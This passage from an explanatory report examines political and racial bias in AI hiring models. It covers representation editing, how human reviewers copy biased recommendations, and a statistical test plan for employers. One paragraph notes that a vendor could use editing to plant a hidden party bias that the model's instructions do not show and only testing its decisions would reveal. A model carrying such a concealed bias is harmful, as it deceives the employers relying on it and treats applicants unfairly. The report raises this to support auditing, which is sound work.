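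Xu and colleagues used the edits to study causes and do not propose them as a remedy, but their approach suggests how to adapt the method to hiring. To find the direction, a developer could replace the tweets with paired applications in which a party cue changed the score. The developer would then need to test the edit on new cues and jobs. Countries with several large parties would probably need several directions. Language may be less of an obstacle, since *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing can shift a model's leaning in multiple languages.

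Like redaction, a successful edit could still remove too much, for example by making the model undervalue the negotiating experience in a union job. A political party hiring a campaign manager would need to switch the edit off. A vendor could also use the same technique to bias a model towards one party. The bias would not appear in the model's instructions, so an employer would have to test the model's decisions to find it.

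### Human review

Many employers rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington reports that in one survey, 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. A reviewer can ask for context, recognise unusual but relevant experience and hear an appeal. In principle, this makes human review better than any automatic method at judging applicants on what is relevant to the job.

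*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested whether reviewers correct a biased model. The researchers asked 528 Americans, recruited online, to choose three of five applicants for various jobs. Four applicants were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. All five were men. Participants had four minutes for each decision, first without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made these recommendations neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Participants who avoided the unqualified applicant always had to choose more people from one group than from the other.

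For high-status jobs, the results were as follows:

| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Chance that a participant favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favour White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favour the other group | 0% | 9% |

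Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. A low opinion of the recommendations gave limited protection, as participants who rated them as poor still moved strongly towards non-White applicants when the recommendations severely favoured those applicants. Experience in hiring made no detectable difference.

Some participants took a test of unconscious associations before they chose, and the University of Washington reports that this reduced bias by 13 percent. The evidence for this is weak because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

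The participants had little time and nothing at stake, so a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might be more careful. But reviewers might be worse at correcting political bias. These participants treated the racial groups equally when they chose alone, whereas people in the scholarship experiment by Iyengar and Westwood strongly favoured their own party. A reviewer might therefore correct a model's bias only when it goes against their own politics.

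Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human reviewer do not solve this problem. Employers can at least make the review more independent. The reviewer could read the application and record a score before seeing the model's, and could check a random sample of rejections as well as the shortlist. The employer could also plant a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

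### A test plan for an employer

An employer should test the whole system it uses, including any redaction, scoring rule and human review. It should decide beforehand how large a gap in interview rates between the two parties' applicants it will tolerate. Two percentage points is a reasonable limit for a large employer, since with 10,000 applicants from each party, a gap of that size would mean about 200 fewer interviews for one side.

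The number of résumés needed depends on the size of the gap, *g*, and on the share of pairs that get different answers, *d*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate number of pairs is

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*².

| Pairs with different answers | Pairs needed for a 2-point gap | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,180 | 190 |
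| 10% | 1,960 | 310 |
| 16% | 3,140 | 500 |

A pilot of a few hundred pairs will give a rough value for *d*. If *d* is 16 percent, a full test of 3,140 pairs will measure the gap to within about 1.4 points. An employer that also wants to detect a 5-point gap in each type of job needs about 500 pairs per type. Most small employers don't have that many résumés, so they should ask the vendor to run the test on the employer's settings and share the results.

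In the United States, each résumé needs at least three versions: one with a Democratic cue, one with a Republican cue and one with equally useful experience that has no party connection. Comparing all three raises the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by three, which increases the number of résumés needed from 3,140 to about 4,190. In Sweden, comparing each of the eight parliamentary parties with the neutral version would take about 5,110 résumés.

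The political cues should vary in strength and prestige. Some versions of an application might name a party, while others might mention a campaign job or an advocacy group. Proxies for party, such as colleges, need a separate test because changing the college can also change the applicant's qualifications.

Running each version of a résumé several times helps when résumés are scarce. If the differences in the model's answers come entirely from randomness, five runs per version cut the number of résumés needed from 3,140 to about 630, with the same total number of requests. The reduction is much smaller if party consistently helps some applicants and hurts others. The analysis should use one average difference per résumé, because five runs on one résumé are not five separate applicants.

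Employers should test the model with the prompts they actually use, including the full job description, the company's account of its culture and the real cut-off, because a gap may not appear with a simpler prompt. An employer that uses the model for both hiring and layoffs should test the two separately, because in Rozado's experiments the preference for women disappeared when the models chose people for layoffs, evictions and other bad outcomes.

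The employer should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, the vendor changes its software or someone rewrites the instructions. Using the same résumés each time makes the results comparable, but each round should also include some new ones, in case a fix works only on the old set. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version available until the new one has passed the test.
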